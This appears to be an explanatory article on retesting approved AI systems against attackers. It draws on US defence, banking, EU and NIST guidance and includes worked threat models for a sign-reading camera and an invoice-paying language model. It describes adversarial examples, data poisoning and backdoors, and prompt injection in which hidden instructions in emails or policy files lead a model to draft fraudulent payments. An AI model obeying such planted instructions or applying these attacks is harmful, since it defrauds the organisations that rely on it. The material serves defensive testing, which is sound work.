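# Adversarial revalidation of AI systems: testing again when attackers, data or uses change

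## What revalidation is and why attackers need tests of their own

Adversarial revalidation is retesting an AI system after an organisation has approved it, to find out whether the approval still holds when people try to make the system fail. Attackers may alter its visual input, forge the signals it relies on, feed it false records or plant instructions in the text it processes. The practice combines software security, where testers act as attackers, with test and evaluation, the branch of engineering that gathers evidence about a system before anyone depends on it.

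Suppose a bus company has approved a camera system that recognises road signs and brakes for stop signs. In acceptance tests it read 99.9% of signs correctly, and two years later it still does. Meanwhile, someone has found that sticking a certain pattern of marks on a stop sign makes the system report a speed limit. The accuracy figure is still correct, but it no longer supports the approval on any road where a marked sign might stand. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), by a committee advising the US Air Force, cites a well-known demonstration of this weakness, in which researchers altered the appearance of stop signs and a classifier labelled them as speed limit signs.

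### What an approval covers

The *authorised use* of a system is the task, users, setting, data sources and permitted actions for which an organisation has approved it. For the sign reader, that might mean warning trained drivers and applying the brakes, on the company's own routes, with factory-fitted cameras. These details matter because a model that suits one use can be wrong for another. The National Academies committee noted that a military image recogniser may need high precision (few false identifications among those it reports) for targeting but high recall (few objects missed) for surveillance, and that developers who tune for one give up some of the other.

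*Validation* means gathering evidence that a system is fit for its authorised use. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) places validation between verification and accreditation. Verification establishes that a trained model performs its task reasonably well on data kept out of its training. Validation establishes that this performance is adequate for the intended environment and way of working. This is a stricter requirement, because a model can do well on a tidy dataset that looks nothing like the conditions in which it will be used. Accreditation is a designated authority's approval of the system for a specific intended use.

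In *revalidation*, testers return to the evidence behind a system's approval, check which parts still hold, and replace those that do not. A change in the system, in its use or in what attackers know how to do can call for it. A first approval starts without evidence, usually before anyone relies on the system, whereas revalidation deals with a system in daily service and can reuse much of the existing evidence. After the discovery of the marked stop sign, for example, the bus company can keep its tests of the camera in rain and at dusk, but any evidence it had about tampering no longer holds.

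Monitoring is separate from revalidation. Staff who monitor a system track error rates, complaints or drift in the incoming data, so they learn about what has already happened. They cannot see whether the system would resist an attack that nobody has tried yet. They may also miss an attack that worked, because a forged document that the system accepts as genuine looks like every other accepted document in the log. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, treats the two activities separately. It requires a programme to have a plan for monitoring the system and its manager to set the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding.

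### Why a good average is weak evidence against an attacker

An accidental failure occurs when the world happens to present a system with something it handles badly. An adversarial failure occurs when a person picks an input, signal or record because the system handles it badly. Ordinary testing measures exposure to accidents. Testers draw a sample of inputs resembling those the system will meet, count the errors and report the share of correct answers. Write p(x) for the probability that an input x turns up in ordinary use, and let e(x) be 1 if the system gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Then

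error rate = Σ p(x) · e(x)

and accuracy is one minus that sum. Each term carries the weight p(x), so an input that almost never turns up by itself adds almost nothing to the total, however serious the failure. An attacker substitutes a different distribution and puts all the weight on inputs where e(x) is 1. Sampling from p, however large the sample, does not estimate that second sum.

A system that is 99.9% accurate and handles 10,000 ordinary inputs a day makes about ten errors a day, scattered over unrelated cases. Its owners may reasonably accept them. But an attacker can look for a failing input just by trying ordinary inputs at random. Each try has a 0.1% chance of finding one, so the chance of finding at least one in n tries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That chance passes 50% at 693 tries and reaches 95% at about 3,000, which a script can easily run if nothing limits the rate of queries. If the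 system always gives the same answer to the same input, the attacker can then repeat the failing input and get an error every time, while the error rate for everyone else stays at 0.1%.

This arithmetic holds only if the attacker can tell when the system has erred and can use any error. An attacker who needs one particular error, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit sign, may have to search for much longer or use methods that work better than random trial. But the 0.1% figure covers only inputs like those in the test sample. Attackers can also use inputs that no ordinary user would produce, and a system with a perfect test score can fail on any number of these.

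The daily error count is unlikely to reveal an attack. Two successful attacks a day would raise it from about ten to about twelve, well within normal variation, and two fraudulent payments or two missed stop signs may be all the attacker wants. Redundancy, the usual engineering remedy for rare errors, is also much less effective against an attacker. If the bus had a second recogniser with the same error rate, and accidental errors affected the two independently, both would misread the same sign about once in a million readings. But an attacker looks for a mark that defeats both at once, so the errors are no longer independent and that estimate doesn't apply.

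The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that many machine-learning models are either highly sensitive to small changes in their inputs or prone to worst-case errors that are large and hard to describe statistically. It adds that some of those errors occur in conditions so rare in operations that the risk is tolerable. That reasoning is sound for accidents but not when someone can steer the system into the rare conditions, which is the main reason to test separately for attackers.

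### Four routes of attack

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of a system's life when they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Sorting attacks by how the attacker reaches the system also helps in planning tests, since each route needs a different kind of test.

The marked stop sign is an *adversarial example*, a genuine input that somebody has changed on purpose to make a model give a wrong output. The change can be so slight that a person would overlook it.

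In *spoofing*, the attacker presents a forged identity, object or signal as genuine, such as a cloned voice on a bank's telephone line or a false satellite positioning signal. The recognition software may work as designed, but the mistake is to assume that whatever reaches the sensor is what it appears to be.

*Deceptive data* are false or manipulated records that a system learns from or relies on. *Data poisoning* means placing such records in training data, user feedback or retrieval sources (the documents a system looks up while answering) to change the system's behaviour. It can create a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the attacker's chosen trigger is present.

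The last route is malicious content that a system treats as instructions. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots and many software agents, receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping that a model processing it for someone else will follow them. In a *jailbreak*, the user writes the malicious input themselves to get the model to do something its developer forbids.

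As the OECD outlines it, NIST's scheme also includes privacy attacks and attacks through the supply chain, beyond these four routes. Privacy attacks matter for revalidation mainly because they can help attackers prepare other attacks. The National Academies committee pointed out that an attacker who reconstructs parts of a model's training data can use them to craft better adversarial examples.

Ordinary tests catch some attacks. The committee observed that a test on held-back data will expose poisoning that lowers a model's general performance below the required level. But a backdoored model can score normally on the same test until the trigger appears, and the committee judged it intractable to test every possible trigger. For backdoors that would degrade performance, the committee suggested that testers simulate one, make the model fail, and check whether the run-time monitor detects the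 failure. This tests the monitor but does not show whether the model contains a real backdoor.

### Access, red teams and success rates

The difficulty of an attack depends a good deal on what the attacker can see. *White-box* attackers can inspect a model's internals and calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. *Black-box* attackers see only outputs and have to learn by trial and error. Attacks often transfer between models, which narrows the gap between the two. An attacker can develop an adversarial example on a model that anyone can download, then use it against one whose internals are hidden.

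The National Academies committee formally found that published attacks require unimpeded access to the underlying model and are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with conventional protections. Later in the same chapter, it acknowledged that such attacks might still succeed by transferring from more accessible models. The finding is easier to accept for a weapon on a closed network than for a commercial assistant that reads email from strangers, because an attacker can send the assistant a prompt injection in an ordinary message without direct access to the model. A test result therefore means little unless the tester states the *threat model*, which consists of the attacker's access, goals, knowledge, resources and number of attempts.

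In *red teaming*, people or programs act as attackers to find failures before real attackers do. A test team working from requirements checks whether the system meets them, while a red team looks for anything that will break the system, including things no requirement mentions. The failures it finds can then become repeatable trials in the regular test programme, which is why the committee called for a very close relationship between red teams and the test organisation.

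Testers commonly report the results of such trials as an *attack success rate*, which is the share of either attack attempts or attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches the goal. If a red team attacks 100 tasks ten times each and succeeds exactly once in each of 40 tasks, its success rate is 4% of attempts (40 of 1,000) but 40% of tasks (40 of 100). A reader who doesn't know that the 4% is a share of attempts will badly underestimate an attacker who is willing to try each task ten times. Accuracy describes performance on a population of ordinary inputs, whereas an attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers thought of and had the resources to run, so a low rate may reflect a strong system or a weak red team.

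### How adversarial testing entered test and evaluation

The US Air Force had about 75 years of practice in testing aircraft and weapons when it asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, to examine how it tested AI. The resulting study, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), found that no modern AI capability had yet come through the standard process for a major acquisition programme and that testers had largely relied on ad hoc procedures. The committee thought that the basic principles of systems engineering carried over from aircraft to AI, but it also listed differences, including adversarial attacks against models and the need to keep testing fielded systems that change as they learn.

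The National Academies committee treated adversarial testing as an extension of cybersecurity testing. It wanted testers to add attacks on the AI component's availability, integrity and confidentiality to the intrusion tests they already ran. It noted that stolen credentials, network flaws and compromised software often matter more than the newer kinds of attack, and that a strong conventional defence blocks many of the newer ones too. But it also described attacks that need no intrusion. An adversary can use camouflage or decoys to influence what a sensor records, and therefore what a model later learns.

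The committee wrote that developers design their defences to thwart known attacks, and that such defences are not effective against novel ones. If that is right, evidence that a defence works begins to lose value when somebody invents an attack its designers had not considered, even if the system and its users stay the same. The committee stated this without qualification, but it was drawing on the research literature and reported no attack trials of its own in that chapter. It also complained that the literature relied on benchmark datasets that poorly represent operational attacks, which is a reason for caution about both reported failures and reported successes of defences.

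Official guidance has since become more specific. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, in force since December 2024, requires tests of survivability and lethality to include data poisoning, evasion (deceiving a system into inaccurate results) and extraction. Testers hold an independent dataset that developers never see and enlarge it over time. Each programme's test strategy must also name the measures that testers will evaluate again during service, partly because the threat environment changes quickly. This requirement is close to revalidation, though it does not use that name. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is not binding, advises building adversarial attacks into test cases and updating test data regularly as threats evolve.

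The manual explicitly excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it contains no settled procedure for testing prompt injection. According to Executive Gov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, the department has since invited companies to offer evaluation software that supports adversarial trials and trials of AI agents, and can test models continuously in difficult simulated settings. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that as of March 2026 the department also planned to revise its broader test and evaluation policies for weapon systems by the end of the year.

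## Changes that make earlier test evidence out of date

When the bus company's sign reader passed its acceptance tests, the testers had tried one release of the software, on the company's own routes, against the kinds of tampering they thought plausible. An approval that rests on those tests has the same limits, whether or not anybody wrote them down. The argument for revalidation runs as follows:

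1. A test result concerns one version of a system, one use of it and one assumed attacker.
2. The approval relies on that result.
3. So a material change in the version, the use or the attacker weakens the approval.

### How far a test result reaches

People test one bus to learn about the fleet, so a result that held only for one software build on one afternoon would be useless. A result carries over to new conditions when there is good reason to think the difference doesn't matter. Such reasons are easy to find for ordinary performance, since a camera that reads thousands of signs correctly on one route will probably do so on a similar one. They are harder to find for attacks, because an attacker looks for differences that do matter. A retrained model can have the same accuracy as its predecessor but misread a different set of marked signs.

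Earlier test evidence can still hold when new attackers have less access and fewer attempts than the testers had. If a red team could inspect the model's internals, had unlimited attempts and still failed, that is fair evidence that an outsider with ten attempts and the same methods would fail too. But an outsider's failure in ten attempts is very little evidence that the model would resist a better-equipped attacker. When the model itself changes, testers should presume that an attack which beat the old version will beat the new one until they have tried it, because attacks often transfer between related models. They have much less reason to presume that the new version will resist everything the old one resisted.

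Approval does not always depend on a good test result. A bank may have approved voice recognition on its telephone line mainly because a clerk calls the customer back before any large transfer. A better method of cloning voices then weakens the case for approval less than it would on an unattended line. In other cases, an official has seen a poor test result and knowingly accepted the risk. The approving authority therefore needs to record which results its decision depended on. Without that record, nobody can work out later what a change has undermined, and the organisation must either retest everything or rely on evidence that may be out of date.

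A change can weaken an approval without showing that it was wrong. The system may be as robust as before, or more so, but its owner no longer has good grounds for believing that. New tests are needed, perhaps with temporary limits on use, but the change alone is not a reason to switch the system off.

A change is material if it could plausibly shift a test result far enough to alter the decision to approve. This definition is slightly circular, because sometimes only a test can show whether a change is material. Testers can get round this by rerunning a sample of old attacks. If the outcomes differ, the change is material, but matching outcomes are less informative because the sample may have missed the attacks that now work.

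### Whether anyone can afford it

Suppliers revise language models often, and researchers keep publishing attacks. If every such event cancelled an approval, a conscientious organisation would do little except test. US banks had some experience of this problem under SR 11-7, the supervisory guidance that applied from 2011 until April 2026. The consultancy KPMG argues that the guidance's rigidity often led banks to use substantial validation capacity on models that posed immaterial risk. It also describes annual reviews that banks designed to meet supervisors' expectations. KPMG has a commercial interest in helping banks redesign these programmes, but the complaint is believable because it describes risk managers with flat budgets and a growing number of models.

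A change calls for renewing only the evidence it affects. Suppose the bus company's full attack tests take 100 working days: 30 on altered signs, 25 on forged positioning signals, 25 on poisoned training data and 20 on intrusion into the vehicle's network. In one year, one material change occurs in each area. Repeating all the tests after each change would take 400 days, whereas renewing only the affected ones would take at most 100, and probably fewer, because testers can often add a new attack to trials they already know how to run.

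This reply works less well for language models. The bus has fairly separate parts, so a new positioning receiver doesn't change the sign reader. In an office assistant, a single model may read the email, interpret the request and choose which program to run, so a new version of that model affects nearly every test result. The savings then have to come from automating the tests or from putting safeguards outside the model, where model updates don't change them.

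### A silent update, a wider public and a new attack

A company might use a supplier's language model to read invoices and prepare payments. If the supplier replaces the model but keeps the same product name, the company's test reports describe a model it no longer uses, and the people who could order a retest may not know that the model has changed.

Contracts can prevent some unannounced changes to a model. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires US national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Few private customers have the bargaining power to demand this, but they can ask for a fixed version, or send the model the same probe questions every day and look for changes in its answers.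 A change is a reason to investigate, but steady answers don't prove that the model is the same, and neither result shows how well it resists attack.

Some of the company's evidence is still valid after the update. If ordinary software blocks every payment above £500 until a person approves it, earlier tests of that block still apply, provided the update didn't change that software. Earlier tests of whether a forged invoice can trick the model into preparing a payment are now out of date. The supplier may well have made the model harder to fool, but the company can't rely on that until somebody has checked.

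An owner may also make a change without recognising it as one. For example, a city council might take an assistant that helps staff answer questions about housing benefit and put it on the public website. The model and code stay the same, so the software change log is empty, but the users and setting, which are part of the authorised use, have changed. The likely attacker has changed too. Council employees have logins and could lose their jobs for misusing the assistant, while a member of the public may face neither constraint and can send questions by script.

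Suppose one attack attempt in 1,000 got the assistant to reveal confidential guidance, and the council had assumed a disloyal employee would make 50 attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. For a stranger who makes 5,000 attempts, it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The measured rate of one in 1,000 may still be correct, but the council can no longer draw the same conclusion from it. It should recalculate, and then add attacks that the staff tests left out, since outsiders may use methods with a higher success rate. The sample behind its accuracy figures also no longer represents ordinary use, because members of the public ask different questions from trained staff and word them differently.

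Finally, suppose nothing changes at the bus company, but a research group publishes a new way to mark stop signs. The old tests still correctly show that the camera resisted the old marks, and the weakness was there all along. But the company should now expect a different attacker, because anyone can read about the method instead of having to discover it. If the company's threat model assumed attackers who use known methods, it now covers more attacks than it did when the company approved the system.

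Organisations can easily miss a newly published attack because it doesn't show up in the change log or the error rates, so somebody has to follow the research. Before any track testing, a specialist can check whether the attack needs access that the threat model rules out on good grounds, or exploits a type of model that the company doesn't use. If neither applies, testers should adapt the attack to the company's own camera and try it. An attack copied unchanged from a paper may fail for trivial reasons, and that failure would be poor evidence of safety.

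### Directive 3000.09 and the adaptive adversary

Weapons policy deals with changing attackers more directly than most civilian rules do. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It does not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms.

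The directive requires testing to provide sufficient confidence that these weapons will function as anticipated in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary watches how a weapon behaves and then changes its decoys, camouflage or jamming, so good results against earlier decoys do not meet that standard for long. The directive's definition of failure covers spoofing, decoys and enemy infiltration of the supply chain as well as coding errors and human mistakes, so a weapon that an enemy has tricked counts as having failed, just as one that has broken down does.

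Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, such as certain ones that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. If the department later modifies an approved weapon, the new version must go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

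However, the clause applies to modified versions and variants of approved weapons. If the enemy invents a new decoy while the weapon stays unchanged, the text does not clearly require a new senior review. One could argue that the officials approved the weapon only against the countermeasures they expected at the time. That is a reasonable account of what the evidence supports, but it goes further than the text.

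Section 3 of the directive, on testing, fills part of the gap and applies however the department bought the weapon. Any change made after initial operational testing, the main trial under realistic conditions, must go through appropriate verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must look for new "operating states", meaning new values of the variables that describe the system's status. Under the direction of the department's head of operational testing, each new or revised state gets its own additional tests, while a change in how the system can move between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. For instance, if engineers add a standby mode to a weapon, testers can examine that mode, but allowing the weapon to go directly from searching to engaging may have wider effects that require testing the whole weapon again.

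The part of the department that owns the weapon must also arrange monitoring to identify when changes in the design or the "operational environment" call for more tests. The purpose is to maintain confidence that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by unauthorised parties. New countermeasures probably call for new tests of an unmodified weapon, though not necessarily for a new senior review. Section 3 opens with the aim of confidence against adaptive adversaries, which would make little sense if a new enemy technique never prompted a test. Whether a new countermeasure counts as a change in the environment is still debatable, because the senior review clause lists environments and countermeasures separately, which suggests that the drafters saw them as different things. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the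 waiver clause does not mention Section 3.

There is little public evidence of how well any of this works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review or would go through it. GAO later surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects, including weapons and other tools. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of them did not know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment. Ten projects are too few to establish a rate for the more than 300 AI projects under way, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, a retest rule that depends on monitoring will not work for a project that has no monitoring.

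### The revision ordered in June 2026

The directive's text may soon change. The White House memorandum ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to issue an update within 90 days and review the directive every year. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline for the update was 3 September.

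No updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after that deadline. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's next steps for a new autonomous weapons command, and a revised directive was not among them. This is weak evidence, since the department could have revised the policy without announcing it. For now, the 2023 version remains the one outsiders can examine.

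The stated reason for the yearly review is that AI capabilities are evolving rapidly. It does not mention enemy adaptation, although the review would be a natural occasion to consider it. The memorandum also ordered officials to draw up, within 120 days, standard methods for testing and validating AI in national security, including methods for the "sustainment" (upkeep in service) of high-security systems. Those methods could set how often testers should repeat attack tests, but officials will publish them only where they consider it appropriate.

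### What civilian rules treat as a reason to retest

US bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they consider most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, ties the timing of validation to a model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and practical limits such as scarce data. Under the guidance, monitoring should account for changes in products, clients, data and market conditions, and a bank that wants to use a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis. The guidance covers changed systems and uses well, but it does not name a changed attacker as a reason to validate again.

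A bank could treat new fraud techniques as a change in its clients or data, and a sensible fraud department would. But the guidance's main check is to compare a model's outputs with later outcomes, which works only for attacks that have already happened and been discovered. The guidance is also not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, the systems most exposed to prompt injection. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes that the agencies plan to ask for information about both, so more specific guidance may follow.

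Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the Act's pre-market check, after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A newly published attack changes neither the system nor its purpose, so it could leave the system less resilient than Article 15 requires without triggering a new assessment.

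The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise planned updates to medical devices that use AI before they are made. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects it expects. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. This answers part of the objection about cost, because the manufacturer and the agency agree on the retest before the change happens. However, the manufacturer has to know in advance what will change, and attackers do not announce their plans.

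In its principles for evaluating misuse safeguards (measures to stop people from using advanced models to do harm), the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to plan for assessment after deployment as well as before it. Such a plan could include retesting when a new jailbreak is discovered. Like the bank guidance, the principles are voluntary. The formal civilian triggers in the EU and at the FDA cover changes in the product or its purpose, so an organisation that follows only those rules has to add changes in attackers to its own list of triggers.

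### When to retest and which results to keep

In calendar-based retesting, an organisation tests again on fixed dates. In event-based retesting, it tests again when something on an agreed list happens, such as a new model version, a new group of users or a relevant new attack. Fixed dates are simple to enforce but slow to catch changes. If a material change is equally likely at any time of year, an annual test will find it six months later on average and twelve months later at worst. Quarterly tests cut the average to six weeks, at about four times the cost. Event-based testing can begin at once, but only if somebody notices the event and recognises that it is on the list, so it fails when a supplier changes a model without telling anyone.

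It makes sense to use both event triggers and expiry dates. An event should prompt tests of whatever it affects, and each result should stop counting after its expiry date until someone has reviewed it. That date should depend on how quickly the relevant attacks change and how much harm a missed attack could do. Setting the same date for every system would bring back the wasted effort that KPMG describes.

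To decide which old results to keep, testers need to know which components, data, users, settings and assumptions about the attacker each result depended on. If the change can't affect any of these, the result is still valid. If it affects only an assumption, such as the number of attempts in the council's case, testers may be able to recalculate from the existing measurement. If it affects the behaviour they measured, they need a new test. Where they are unsure, they can rerun a sample of the old attacks and retest the whole group if any outcome differs.

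A US memorandum on counter-drone weapons, signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 28 September 2026, applies a similar rule. The armed services may repeat a safety review of a weapon that is set up and used in the same way only if a material change has brought a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that approvers must use earlier clearances and test results to speed up decisions for commanders "facing the same threat". The "same threat" condition is important and easy to apply carelessly. Two bases might both face small drones, but a jammer that stops radio-controlled drones at one base may do nothing against drones that steer themselves at the other.

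Repairs need the same scrutiny as any other change. Suppose the bus company responds to the marked stop signs by installing a filter that blurs fine detail, so that the marks no longer work. The blur may also make distant signs harder to read in poor light. The attack had left the test results from rain and dusk intact, but the filter puts them in doubt. Anyone who wants to keep an old result should therefore have to explain why the change cannot have affected it. If those who want a retest had to make the case instead, an old result would stand whenever nobody had looked for a problem.

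## Turning threat assumptions into a test plan

To decide whether a change undermines an old test result, testers need to know what sort of attacker the original test assumed, which should be in the threat model. A threat model is useful only if each assumption in it settles something practical, such as what testers may look at, what they may alter and when they have to stop.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) turned this idea into a general method for testing classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate email. The designer states the attacker's goal, knowledge and ability to change data, and works out the attacker's best strategy. The designer then alters the test data according to that strategy and measures the classifier's performance again.

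In the researchers' spam example, the attacker wanted to get as much spam as possible past a filter, knew exactly how the filter weighed each word, and could add or disguise a limited number of words per message. Eight versions of the filter performed very similarly without an attack, so a designer could have picked any of them. As the researchers raised the limit on changed words, performance fell at very different rates, and one version clearly held up best. All the spam got through once the attacker could change 30 to 50 words per message, depending on the version. So a claim that a filter resists tampering means little unless it states how many words the attacker can change.

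*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current NIST taxonomy, separates predictive AI, which mostly assigns labels or scores, from generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In both cases an attacker may want to stop other people using the system, make it produce what the attacker wants, or extract private information. With generative AI, an attacker may also want to get round the developer's restrictions on use. The attacker may be able to query the generative model, tamper with its training data, change the model itself, or control "resources", the documents and web pages that the model reads as it works. Testers can use the taxonomy as a checklist, but it sets no acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use.

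### Eight questions about the attacker

A usable threat model covers who would attack, what they want and know, what they can alter, observe and spend, how often they can try, and what would expose them. Each of these determines part of the test.

Testers start with the access the likely attacker would have, such as an employee's login for an employee or only an outside email address for a stranger. They count an attack as successful if it achieves that attacker's goal. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish attackers who need one particular error from those who can use any error. A vandal might be content to make a self-driving bus misread any sign, while someone trying to cause a crash needs it to miss a stop sign. A test that counts every misreading would overstate how often the attacker trying to cause a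 crash succeeds.

The testers' access to the system depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. Biggio and colleagues ask the designer to decide separately whether the attacker knows the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the classifier uses), the learning method and the finished model's parameters, and whether the attacker gets any feedback. Many attackers fall between white-box and black-box, which Vassilev and colleagues call grey-box. For instance, an attacker may know which public model a company uses but not the instructions the company gave it. The plan should also state whether the testers know about the defences, since "black-box" leaves that unclear.

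The changes testers may make depend on what the attacker can alter. Gilmer and colleagues describe attackers with varying degrees of freedom. The most restricted attacker receives a random input and may make only changes that nobody could notice. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has more freedom and can crop the picture openly, because viewers won't mind as long as they can follow the fight. Other attackers can build an input from scratch, provided that it doesn't look suspicious or that it still works, as a malicious program must. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

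Testers receive the same feedback the attacker would, which might be a numerical score, a yes or no, or nothing until money arrives days later. The number of tries the attacker would have becomes the testers' query limit. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) write in *AttackBench* that researchers bias comparisons between new and old attacks by allowing them different numbers of calls to the target model. Revalidation can be biased in the same way. If a red team had 100 queries last year and has 1,000 this year, a higher success rate may reflect only the larger allowance. The limit should cover only attempts on the live system, because an attacker with a copy of the same model can practice on it as often as they like.

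Query counts are a poor measure of the resources an attack requires. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. A test plan therefore needs a budget in days of skilled work, and perhaps in money, as well as a query limit.

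The attacker's risk of being caught determines when a test run should end. If a website bans users at their first forbidden upload, the run should end there too. But if an attacker can open a new account in a minute, the testers should be allowed to do the same, and that minute should count against their time budget.

### One model, two authorised uses

Suppose the company that uses a language model to read invoices first approved the model for summarising internal policy documents for staff. In that use, the model reads files from the company's library and shows a summary to the employee who asked for it. The company now wants to approve the model for reading suppliers' emails and preparing payments. The model would read the accounts inbox and draft payments in the accounting software, which automatically pays drafts of up to £500 and holds anything larger until a clerk approves it.

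| | (a) Summarising policies | (b) Preparing payments |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers | An employee who can edit policies; an outsider whose document staff import into the library | A stranger posing as a supplier; a criminal who controls a supplier's mailbox; a dishonest supplier |
| What they want | A summary that misstates a rule, such as the limit on expenses | Money in their own account, or payment of an inflated invoice |
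| Entry points (what they can alter) | Policy text, comments and hidden text in files | Email text, attachments, sender details and requests to change bank details |
| What they know | The house style and, for an employee, how the assistant usually behaves | Little about the company's set-up, but perhaps which model it uses |
| What they observe | An employee sees the summary at once; an outsider sees nothing | Whether money arrives or a clerk writes back |
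| What they can spend | A few hours of one person's time | Weeks of skilled work, if the likely takings cover it |
| How often they can try | Many trial summaries, but few saved edits | Hundreds of emails from new addresses, plus rehearsals on another copy of the model |
| What would expose them | A version history that names the editor | A suspicious clerk, or a call to the real supplier |
| Harmful outcome | Staff follow a false rule until somebody notices | The company loses money that it cannot recover |
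| Main test | Testers with an editor's login plant instructions in copies of 50 policies and count the summaries that misstate a rule | Testers with outside email addresses send 200 fraudulent invoices to a copy of the system that uses dummy money, and count wrong drafts and completed payments separately |

Both tests should include attacks that don't depend on AI. Gilmer and colleagues recommend asking whether an attacker would prefer an easier method, and both uses have one. An employee with editing rights can write a false rule into the policy, and the model will summarise it accurately. Hidden instructions are more attractive only because other readers of the policy won't see them. A fraudster can also send a well-forged invoice with no hidden instructions. If the tests for (b) contain only instructions aimed at the model, they will miss this kind of forgery, which is older than language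 models.

The company already has test results for (a). Some of them are useful for (b), as long as both uses run the same version of the model.

| Evidence from (a) | What it is worth in (b) |
|---|---|
| Checks on where the model came from and whether anyone has altered the file | Carries over in full |
| Hidden instructions changed some summaries | Carries over as a warning: testers should presume that similar instructions can change a payment |
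| Hidden instructions failed to change other summaries | Carries over very little: the task is different, and the new attackers have more skill and more to gain |
| The model summarised ordinary policies accurately | Carries over very little: invoices contain tables, amounts and account numbers |
| Editing rights kept outsiders away from the library | Does not carry over: anyone can email the inbox |
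| Employees caught false summaries by opening the original policy | Does not carry over: a clerk sees a draft payment and may never open the email |

The failures carry over better than the successes because the model receives its instructions and its material together as text in both uses. Vassilev and colleagues identify this as the root of many weaknesses in such systems. The successes depended partly on the library, the employees and the low stakes, none of which move with the model to a new use.

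### Testing the controls as well as the model

An organisation can put protection in the model, in the software around it or in human oversight, such as approval of consequential actions. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST lists these as separate categories and asks how their effectiveness varies with the tools an agent has and what it is used for. The document reports no results, so an organisation has to measure for itself how much protection a clerk's approval provides.

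Apruzzese and colleagues argue that threat models should describe the whole system, using Facebook's spam detection as an example. Its layers combine machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block bulk attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The system bases its final decision on several layers and doesn't return it immediately. An attack that beats one model in a laboratory may fail against this system.

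Suppose the testers of the payment system first switch off its controls and send their 200 fraudulent invoices. The model drafts a payment to the testers' account in 40 cases, an attack success rate of 20%. Then they switch the controls on and repeat the trial, and the model produces the same 40 drafts. Thirty of these are for more than £500, and the clerk rejects 27 of them. The other ten drafts go through automatically. In all, 13 fraudulent payments succeed, or 6.5% of attempts.

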